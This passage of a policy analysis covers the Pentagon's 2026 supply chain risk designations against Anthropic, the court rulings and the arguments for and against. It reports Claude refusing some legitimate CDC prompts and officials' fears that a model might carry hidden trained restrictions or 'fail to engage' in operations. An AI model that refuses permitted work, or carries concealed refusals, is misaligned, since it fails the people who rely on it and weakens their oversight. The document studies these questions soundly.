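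Pentagon officials recorded their concern only after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed determinations under both Section 3252 and Section 4713 the next day, and Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. The Pentagon's file contained only one earlier assessment, a contractor's preliminary report dated 26 February, and Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael described. The timing does not prove that the officials invented the concern, but they had used Claude for about two years without recording it.

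The posts also covered far more than the designations did.

| Measure | Who had to stop | What they had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology, for good |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Buying or supplying Anthropic's products for national security systems |
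| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Using Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and on Pentagon contracts |

Under either designation, a company that sells boots to the Army could still run its payroll on Claude, whereas under Hegseth's post it would have had to choose between Claude and the Army. Neither designation gave civilian agencies any reason to act, but they acted on Trump's post within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI platform that day, and the director of the agency that oversees mortgage finance announced that it was dropping Anthropic too. An instruction circulated at the State Department to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", giving the reason as "[p]er POTUS". In the following week, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security cut off access, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended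 it, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had described Anthropic as hostile and as an "unacceptable national security threat". The government's lawyers argued that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating. But the same lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. This weakens their argument, because it implies that a signed contract would not have removed the danger.

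The talks collapsed that week. On 4 March *The Information* published a note Amodei had sent staff on the day of the posts. In it, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". He apologised the next day, according to NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). According to Scientific American, Michael said on X that the talks were dead while Amodei was reportedly trying to revive them. The leak came too late to have caused the designations, but it may have helped end the negotiations.

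### The government's complaints

In his memo of 2 March, Michael feared most that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He also warned that the model could deteriorate as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Michael was wrong about how the technology works. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down after handing over a finished model. A deployed model does not change on its own. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Michael repeated his fear of a shutdown in a sworn declaration on 17 March but left it out of another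 a week later. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that access to deployed models was not the department's "true concern".

The government's lawyers were left with the narrower worry that Anthropic might train its next model to refuse military tasks, or hide a flaw in it, without the Pentagon noticing. At a hearing on 30 July, they argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). This concern is serious because testers can only check the situations they think of. But the government conceded that it applies to every developer's models, so officials needed a further reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

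One reason they gave was that Claude had refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government and its suppliers to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution. Still, the episode gives the government some support, because Anthropic's safeguards had unintentionally obstructed legitimate work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) noted that the appeals court in Washington later relied on refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them.

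Officials had less evidence for their complaint about a military operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to a Pentagon software supplier. He did not say whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or objected to the task itself, and he did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

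Michael had a stronger case about a meeting on 4 December 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could get an exception to one of the limits only by calling the company in real time to ask for it. His memo described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control beyond the two limits, and an exception would have loosened them. But an officer can hardly pause an operation to call a supplier for permission, so a Pentagon negotiator had good reason to dislike the idea.

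Michael also wrote that Anthropic had raised its risk level by exploiting the negotiations for its own public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated those words as direct evidence of retaliation.

In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Neither is one of the two limits, but he may have meant the terms as they stood before Anthropic offered to drop all its other restrictions.

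### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic soon began to lose military suppliers as customers, and corporate customers sent worried enquiries. An investor in defence start-ups said that ten companies in his firm's portfolio were replacing Claude in their defence work, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Trade associations told Lin that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and did not know what to do about products they had already built with Claude's help.

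Anthropic forecast that if the whole ban took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall short by "multiple billions of dollars".

Instead, Anthropic's run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a full year) rose from $14 billion in February to $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and more than $47 billion by late May, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported that the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year before.

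On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

The government cited the growth reported in the spring as proof that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her preliminary injunction had suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the Section 3252 designation since 26 March. The full set of measures had therefore lasted only four weeks, too short to test Anthropic's forecast. But the Section 4713 designation remained in force, so Anthropic grew greatly while it was shut out of Pentagon work and officials kept calling it a danger.

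A developer with fast-growing commercial sales can evidently survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. It is unclear from the figures how much faster Anthropic would have grown without the dispute, or whether it could have kept customers who had to choose between Claude and their military contracts. Anthropic still considered the dispute serious enough to list among the risks in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

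### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The Pentagon found it hard to stop using Claude. In early March its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She could grant exemptions for critical work that had no workable alternative.

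The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the posts, and US forces were using Claude in their operations. On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows, Fortune (2026) reported. By 10 September it had moved 90% of its classified workflows, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

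Hegseth's six months ran out at the end of August, but the Pentagon did not confirm that it had stopped using Anthropic's products until 5 October. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* cited a BBC report that staff had still been using Claude for research and intelligence work the week before. The BBC's sources said Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence, where it and other models helped to identify possible targets. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it is to remove such a model once it has been built into other systems.

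The government used Claude in wartime for seven months, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage it. The government can answer that forces in combat cannot safely stop using a tool immediately, and that it was phasing Claude out as fast as it could.

That answer does not explain why officials sought out Anthropic's newest model. In April the company announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it for defensive work. Amodei discussed collaboration with senior White House officials on 17 April, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model, according to news reports cited by Lin. Pentagon staff also used it, according to the BBC's sources. Freedom Bunker reported that Michael told CNBC in May that the model was "a separate national security moment". That distinction is reasonable, because using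 a model to find flaws in software is different from depending on it in combat, but it would still be strange to seek help securing the country's software from a company suspected of sabotage.

The appeals court's ruling of 25 September lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar civilian agencies from using Claude (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Trump met Amodei twice at the White House around the end of September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

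Two days later CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for "those things that they refuse to do". His answer was narrower than the department's October statement and leaves open whether some offices still use Claude for other work.

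## The case for the government: public money and public power come with conditions

When the appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September 2026, Emil Michael welcomed the decision on X, writing that "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Much of the government's case against Anthropic rests on that idea. Officials also argue that they could not count on Claude to work when they needed it. In their disputes with universities and broadcasters, they argue that nobody is entitled to public money and that powerful institutions must obey the law like everyone else.

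Few outsiders have supported the government in court. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), fifteen sets of outside parties, including former service secretaries and retired senior officers, filed briefs for Anthropic. The only outside brief for the Pentagon came from the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump. Two of the three judges still sided with the Pentagon.

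### Elected officials decide how to use force

AFPI argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. Leigh Ann O'Neill said in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (2026) that operational control cannot depend on "a private permission structure". Acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote in April that control over military operations belongs to the President and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News (2026).

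Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop funding a war, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many people like the two limits Anthropic chose, but another developer's owners might, for example, oppose defending Taiwan and forbid the use of their model in planning for it. If every supplier could set such limits, the armed forces would have to follow several companies' ethical codes at once, none of which the public had chosen. People who support Anthropic's limits might not accept the same power in the hands of a company they distrust.

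This is a strong argument against letting a supplier approve individual operations, as Michael says Anthropic proposed in December 2025, but a much weaker one against a supplier that declines to sell its product for certain uses, because the military can still decide to do those things with another tool. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and if that was true, Anthropic had no veto. The argument would be stronger if only one company could supply what the military needed, or if all the leading developers adopted the same limits. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on classified networks, so the Pentagon may have had few ready substitutes for a while.

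Officials who appeal to democratic authority are also bound by the laws of an elected Congress, which set out when the Pentagon may exclude a supplier. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

### Is "lawful" enough of a limit?

The government says it does accept the law as a limit. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

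The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), two groups that campaign for privacy, argued in a brief that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI tools that search the immense collections of sensitive data the Pentagon and other agencies already hold (ACLU and CDT, 2026). For example, the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Federal agencies have bought similar data from brokers without a warrant, and the Court has not decided whether they may. This mattered less when an analyst had to go through the records by hand, but a model can use them to assemble profiles of millions of people.

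The law is even looser on autonomous weapons, which no federal statute bans. The Pentagon's directive, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. A Secretary of Defense can also rewrite the directive.

Supporters of the government can concede all this and still object to Anthropic filling the gap in the law. When a company decides what the law should have forbidden, there are no hearings, votes or appeals. The decision also binds only the company's own customers, so another developer can sell the Pentagon the same capability.

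Because the law is weak, a developer has a good reason to refuse, but the Pentagon does not have to keep buying from it. That weakness does undermine the government's claim that the two limits were pointless, especially since a developer that cannot see how the military uses its model is in no position to challenge the Pentagon's reading of the law.

### Relying on a model whose maker objects

Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, argued that a supplier can endanger operations without intending sabotage, simply by being able to withhold or alter a technology the military depends on. This argument from reliability does not depend on who ought to make military decisions.

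A commander can read the limits in a contract and plan around them, but a refusal that comes from training is harder to anticipate. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said include "balancing helpfulness against harm avoidance". A model that strikes such balances may respond differently to two situations that look identical to a soldier. The Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle told the appeals court in May that the software could contain "red line" restrictions that the government did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, found it reasonable for the department to worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". If that system were intercepting a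 missile, the failure would be just as deadly whether the flaw in training was accidental or malicious.

Officials made this argument less convincing by starting with the false claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use. The worry about hidden restrictions is sounder, but it applies to every developer's models. The best reason for singling out Anthropic is that it had announced which uses it objected to. A company that considers a use wrong is more likely to train its models against that use than one that doesn't, and Anthropic had shown that it could do so. This is reasonable evidence of risk, even if Anthropic is honest.

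But treating stated objections as a security risk gives developers a reason to hide them. A developer with the same misgivings could sign the clause, say nothing and still train its model to be cautious. The Pentagon would then trust that model more than Claude while knowing less about it. Officials who want reliable models need to test every model on military tasks and keep an alternative ready.

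The argument can also justify too much, because it could apply to almost every modern software company. National Law Review warned that under the appeals court's reading of Section 4713, officials could designate an online software provider because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or an app maker because it can send out updates.

### Why not just change supplier?

The obvious objection to the designations is that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude instead, as Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said at the May hearing. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch away from Claude.

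The government replied that ending its own purchases would not keep Claude out of its systems. Defence contractors sell the Pentagon software that contains Claude or that they wrote with its help. The department may have no contract with Anthropic for this software and may not know that Claude was used. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, government lawyers argued that ordinary procurement powers could not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor.

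Judge Lin rejected that reply because Michael's memo did not mention subcontractors. She also thought the ordinary rules already covered them, citing the rule that limits subcontracts with debarred companies. The first criticism is damaging, since courts judge an agency by the reasons it had when it acted. The second is less convincing because debarment normally requires misconduct, which nobody had shown. The rule she cited also does not apply to off-the-shelf commercial products, and a contractor could argue that Claude is one.

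The Pentagon could have taken the milder step of adding a term to its contracts for sensitive systems that excluded any model whose developer restricts lawful military use. That term would have applied equally to every developer, without labeling one of them a security threat. But it would have been slow, because officials would have had to amend a great many contracts and find out where Claude was in use. The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to reviewing each system.

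The subcontractor problem justifies keeping Claude out of targeting software, whoever sells it, but it is a much weaker reason to ban the use of Claude to format a contractor's progress reports, a use the Section 4713 designation may also cover.

### Nobody is entitled to federal money

Officials have used this argument most heavily against universities. In April 2025 Josh Gruenbaum of the General Services Administration and two other officials wrote to Harvard that federal investment "is not an entitlement" and depended on the university upholding civil rights law. Taxpayers have an interest in how institutions use public money, and an institution that finds the conditions intolerable can turn the money down. People who object to this administration's conditions have often supported those of other administrations, such as rules requiring federal contractors to recruit minorities and women.

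The government's best precedent is *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006). Several law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the ban on openly gay people serving. Congress had required universities to give the military the same access as other employers or lose federal money. All eight justices who took part upheld the law. They reasoned that it regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech, since the schools remained free to denounce the military's policy.

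The Justice Department made a similar argument about Anthropic in March 2026, when it told the California court that the company's refusal "is conduct, not protected speech", RTÉ reported. The department added that nobody had tried to restrict what the company said. If a law school's refusal to host recruiters is conduct, a software company's refusal to license certain uses probably is too.

The precedent supports the demand better than it supports the penalties that followed. Congress wrote the recruiting condition into a statute that covered every university and stated the penalty in advance. Hegseth's January memorandum likewise applied to all AI suppliers, and a supplier that refused could expect to lose its Pentagon contracts. But it gave no notice that civilian agencies would drop the supplier too, or that other contractors would have to shun it.

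The *Sindermann* ruling also limits this argument, because it protects critics from losing a government benefit over their speech even if they have no right to the benefit. At the July hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. If an administration could end funding for that reason because no one is entitled to it, it could punish any critic who receives public money, as most US universities and hospitals do.

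### Enforcing the law against powerful institutions

Federal officials have a duty to enforce civil rights law, and the institutions that break it can be rich and well connected. In the 1960s, officials pushed Southern school districts to desegregate by threatening to cut their federal funding under Title VI. Many of those districts called this federal coercion, so a rule that protected any institution that accused officials of overreach would have protected them while they kept their schools segregated.

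Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a related argument about broadcasting. Television stations use public airwaves under free licences, and in return the law requires them to serve the public interest, an obligation that newspapers and podcasts don't have. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a rule that made stations give airtime to people attacked on their programmes. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone to have one.

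Criticising the government does not make an institution immune from enforcement, just as phoning a radio station did not make the teacher Doyle immune from dismissal. Hostility from officials alone does not make enforcement unlawful either. The talking points accompanying one of Trump's executive orders contained hostile remarks, but in 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a union's retaliation claim against the order because the government would have issued it anyway.

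This argument, unlike the others, can justify punishment, but only if there is a violation. An agency cannot easily claim to be enforcing Title VI if it cuts funds without following the procedure in that law. Carr's argument also relies on "the public interest," a standard so vague that an official can invoke it against almost any broadcast he dislikes. *Red Lion* upheld a published rule that applied to all stations, and scarcity is a less convincing reason to treat broadcasters differently now that anyone can stream video. In both fields, it helps to ask whether officials gave the same treatment to institutions that committed the same violation but kept quiet.

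### The developers' own warnings

AI developers have given the government another argument by describing their products as potentially catastrophic. O'Neill accused Anthropic of wanting to be treated as the future of American power "right up until American power asks something of it". Foretek (2026) reported that in November a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI when it urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case.

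If frontier AI could help someone build a biological weapon or make a dictatorship permanent, then a handful of executives should not decide on their own who may use it and for what. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States put nuclear bomb material and the plants that made it under public ownership, rather than leave the weapons to the companies that helped build them. Officials can make this argument without believing the developers' warnings themselves, by saying that Anthropic believes them and that its position is therefore inconsistent.

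Anthropic can answer that it wants public rules for AI and has campaigned for them, so it does not claim that companies should have final authority. But it did claim that authority over two uses of its own product while there were no such rules, and the government is right that this is an uncomfortable amount of power for a private company.

The argument is a much weaker defence of what the Pentagon demanded. The more dangerous a technology is, the stronger the case for limits on everyone who uses it, including the state. Amodei's January essay warned specifically about governments abusing AI. An "all lawful uses" clause removes the developer's limits without replacing them with public ones. In 1946, by contrast, Congress transferred control of nuclear energy to a new civilian commission and created a congressional committee to oversee it.

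### Ending a relationship and punishing a company

The arguments about military authority, reliability and public money are each enough to let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, and critics mostly accept this. A Lawfare analysis found serious legal problems with the designations but agreed that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's perspective. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Leslie Eastman (2026), who supports the ruling, wrote that Hegseth's central point was that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, and Anthropic would hardly disagree.

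If a model is too unpredictable for a weapons system, officials can also exclude it from subcontracts for that work, because the risk is the same whether the Pentagon buys the model directly or as part of a contractor's software. That risk justifies the exclusion even though it can cost the developer far more than losing its own contract.

None of these arguments explains why the agency that oversees mortgage finance had to stop using Claude, or why a boot maker that sells to the Army should have to. Government lawyers described the civilian agencies' decisions as "internal IT housekeeping", but the agencies were following the President's order.

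An official could still defend the wider penalties as a deterrent. If a developer with billions of dollars in commercial sales loses only one contract by refusing, several developers might refuse together and leave the military without a good model. That is probably the best practical reason for punishing Anthropic, and it would explain why Trump and Hegseth acted so publicly. But an official who argues this can no longer claim that the government was only choosing a supplier. The argument also conflicts with what the government's supporters say. Thayer wrote that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", and a company is not free to decline if officials will try to ruin it for doing so.

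## The case against: officials may end a deal but may not punish a refusal

Anthropic and its supporters mostly accept what the government says about its rights as a customer. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company told the appeals court in Washington that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and that it had never challenged this. According to the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War, D.C. Circuit* (2026), former senior national security officials argued that a company may likewise configure its products as it sees fit for lawful uses, and the Pentagon may refuse to buy them. On this view, if the two cannot agree, they part ways, and officials may not then use the government's other powers to punish the company for refusing.

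Defenders of this rule agree on little else. Those who filed friend-of-the-court briefs for Anthropic included civil liberties groups, free-market campaigners, a teachers' union, Catholic theologians and nearly 150 retired judges appointed by both parties. Some have a financial interest, such as Microsoft, which builds Claude into products it sells to the Pentagon.

### The right to criticise

The free speech group FIRE and four allies, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) that officials had stated their own motive. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "ideological whims" and promised to find a "more patriotic service". Michael's memo faulted the company for choosing to "publicly spat" with the department. These complaints concern Anthropic's beliefs and speech,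 and none identifies a fault in the software.

The ACLU and CDT argued that this speech matters because surveillance law and the safeguards against unlawful surveillance are both weak. People rarely learn that the government has watched them, so they can seldom sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it would affect them. A company that sells surveillance tools is better placed to warn the public, because it learns from negotiations what officials want to be able to do. If officials can ruin the company for speaking up, the public loses one of its few sources of warning.

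FIRE also argued that national security does not lower the constitutional standard, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny to a law against aiding terrorist groups but upheld the law.

### Legal authority and a hearing

The rule-of-law argument would apply to Anthropic even if it had said nothing in public. Officials have only the powers Congress gave them, and they must follow the procedures attached to those powers.

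In *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), TechNet and three other technology trade associations argued that the Pentagon had used a narrow power in the 2018 supply chain Act to get the effect of a broader one. The broader power is an order that can remove a supplier's products from all of a department's systems, but officials must first consult an interagency council and weigh factors set by Congress. The narrow power, Section 4713, requires less consultation but applies only to a single purchase or a class of purchases. The associations said the Pentagon's designation under Section 4713 covered every Anthropic product and every Pentagon purchase. The government can answer that a "class" of purchases may be very large.

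The retired judges argued that courts should review the designation like any other government decision, with no exception for national security, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote their brief. In the California case, the former security officials accused the administration of "sentence first, verdict afterwards", according to the Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026). That fairly describes the order of events, since Hegseth announced the designation before Michael wrote his risk assessment. The officials' claim that the designation was a bill of attainder, meaning a punishment without trial, is less convincing. It is doubtful that the ban on such bills binds the President, because the Constitution lists it among the limits on Congress and the states.

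The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, warned that if holding out in a negotiation makes a company an "adversary", officials could designate any supplier that argues about terms. This is a good argument against the Section 3252 designation but a weaker one against the Section 4713 designation, because Section 4713 covers "any person".

The protection this argument offers also depends on what Congress has written, and officials who lose on procedure can try again.

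### Why companies might stop selling

The market argument is that no sensible company sells to a customer who may try to destroy it. Microsoft (2026) told the California court that officials had publicly issued only one comparable order before, in 2025, against the foreign software company Acronis. A contractor could therefore assume that its American suppliers were safe from such orders, but now it must allow for the chance that a contract dispute between the Pentagon and such a supplier will suddenly make the contractor's own product unsellable.

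The Pentagon gave itself six months to adjust, but TechNet reported that officials were asking some contractors among its members to start complying within days or weeks. Claude is hard to remove because programmers use it to write code that ends up throughout a product, and a company often can't tell which lines came from it. Some members expected to need at least six months to replace it. Members also did not know whether Hegseth's post would stop a cloud provider from offering Claude to customers who had nothing to do with the military.

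In *Clawed*, Dean Ball (2026) called Hegseth's post an attempt at "corporate murder" and predicted that it would make investment in American AI more expensive and foreign customers more wary. Ball had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was the main staff drafter of its AI Action Plan, according to the Hoover Institution. He compared the post's threat to the military demanding everyone's search data from Google and blacklisting the company if it objected. He pointed out that the government had not designated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that he said had links to the Chinese military.

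So far, the evidence for these predictions is mixed. Anthropic's record stock market listing suggests the dispute did not scare investors away. Ball had allowed for this, writing that if AI was advancing as fast as he believed, customers might find the best models too valuable to give up. The blogger Zvi, another critic of the Pentagon, wrote in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that he thought the formal notice was illegal but too narrow to be very disruptive. The market argument is more persuasive for ordinary suppliers, which have neither Anthropic's growth nor its lawyers. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), a trade group for app developers told the court that small businesses could not work out what the ban covered.

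### What the military stands to lose

Twenty-two former high-ranking military officials, including past secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, supported Anthropic in California, Newsday (2026) reported. They said the designation endangered the partnerships that give the armed forces new technology, and that civilian leaders weaken a military grounded in the rule of law when they act without legal foundation. In October the former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They said Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI, Foretek (2026) reported.

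The government can reply that it still has plenty of suppliers, since OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal as Anthropic's collapsed. That counters the prediction that nobody will sell, but the penalty also encourages the remaining suppliers to hide their doubts. Commanders would then have a choice of models but less reliable information about when those models fail.

### Experts who stop warning

AI company employees made a similar argument about public debate. On 9 March, 37 engineers, scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic, a rival of their employers (MLex, *OpenAI, Google workers back Anthropic's US challenge to risk designation*, 2026). They included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). The group wrote that the punishment would "chill open deliberation" in their field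 about the risks and benefits of AI.

Outsiders rely heavily on developers to learn how AI models fail, because the company that trains and tests a model usually finds its failures first and can keep them to itself. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons included a technical warning that Claude would make grave mistakes. Officials who punish a company for such a warning discourage future warnings, even if they were right to reject Anthropic's conclusion.

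The employees did speak out, but they all signed in a personal capacity. Google and Amazon each owned at least a tenth of Anthropic in April, yet neither was on the list of supporters that the company gave the appeals court that month. Fear may explain their absence, but they also had ordinary business reasons to stay out, since both sell to the government and compete with Anthropic in AI.

In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Alex Irpan (2026) wrote that he had considered the risk to his career but did not expect much harm. A researcher with less standing, or one whose employer depends on government contracts, might decide not to sign.

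### Where the supporters disagree

Many of Anthropic's supporters also defend the two limits. FIRE considered them reasonable because a model could sift purchased data to infer people's religion, health and politics, or identify who wrote anonymous posts. The Catholic theologians wrote that mass surveillance would violate their Church's teaching on privacy and that the Vatican had opposed autonomous weapons since at least 2013. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI employees told the California court in June about the dangers of lethal weapons that operate without human oversight. Irpan would prefer that such weapons not exist. The only exception he could think of was shooting down an incoming missile when a person has no time to react.

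Microsoft endorsed a narrower principle than Anthropic's. It opposed domestic mass surveillance and any arrangement in which machines "could independently start a war". A drone that chose its own targets in a war already under way would break Anthropic's principle but would not clearly break Microsoft's.

Ball admired AI companies for caring about these dangers but thought a defence contract was the wrong place to deal with them. Suppliers often restrict what the military does with their products, he wrote. A satellite company may exclude certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. But certifying a jet up to a given altitude is a technical judgment, while forbidding the Air Force to fly it any higher is a policy decision. Anthropic's limits seemed to Ball more like policy decisions. He concluded that the military probably should not accept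 such terms and that companies should not try to set them.

Ball nonetheless thought the Pentagon should simply have cancelled the contract, publicly explained why, and dealt with subcontractors through a general procurement rule. Someone can therefore oppose the penalty without wanting Anthropic to control how the military uses its model.

Contractors have long had some say over when the government may use their technology through the terms they negotiate, and the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's limits in 2025. This partly rebuts O'Neill's argument that a company selling into the defence system cannot decide when the country may use its technology. Hegseth was free to change the policy, but the earlier agreement makes it hard to portray the limits as an outrageous demand.

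Supporters also differ over the remedy. The trade associations want officials to follow the supply chain laws as written. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* called for repealing the supply chain risk power, even though it is useful against companies such as Huawei, because the government could not be trusted with it. Repeal would leave the Pentagon less able to act against a supplier that really was working for a hostile state.

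Some human rights groups backed neither side. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and others told the California court that the military's use of Claude to select targets was already illegal because people had too little time to check the targets. They accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of committing war crimes together. In their view, the dispute over two limits left out most of the harm.

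### Is a contract term speech?

FIRE's most ambitious claim is that Claude's safeguards are protected expression. Anthropic's staff choose the values they train into the model, much as editors choose what to print, so making them remove a safeguard would force them to express something they reject. FIRE relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they decide which posts to show.

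That comparison works better for a chatbot discussing politics than for a model choosing targets on a classified network, whose output is an instruction rather than a message to an audience. *Moody* also left the law on AI unsettled. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett questioned whether a company is still expressing itself when it leaves the decisions to an AI system.

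The claim could also make AI less safe, because a developer that wanted no safeguards could use it to challenge a law requiring them. If forcing a developer to remove a safeguard compels speech, forcing it to add one may too. FIRE itself cited a law review article suggesting that making developers train their models on prescribed principles could be compelled speech.

Anthropic's supporters do not need to argue that the contract term itself is protected. Amodei's essay, interviews and public statement are speech on any view, and officials may not punish Anthropic for them. The government can reply that it acted because of the refusal instead, but that does not explain why unrelated agencies stopped buying from Anthropic. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation argued that officials may consider a seller's ethical limits when they buy its product, but may not use unrelated contracts to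 punish it for its opinions.

### Can a press release save a contract?

The rule from the teacher Doyle's case already prevents a contractor from keeping a contract it was about to lose by publicly attacking the department and then claiming retaliation. A supplier that misses its deadlines can still lose its contract, even if it has criticized the department.

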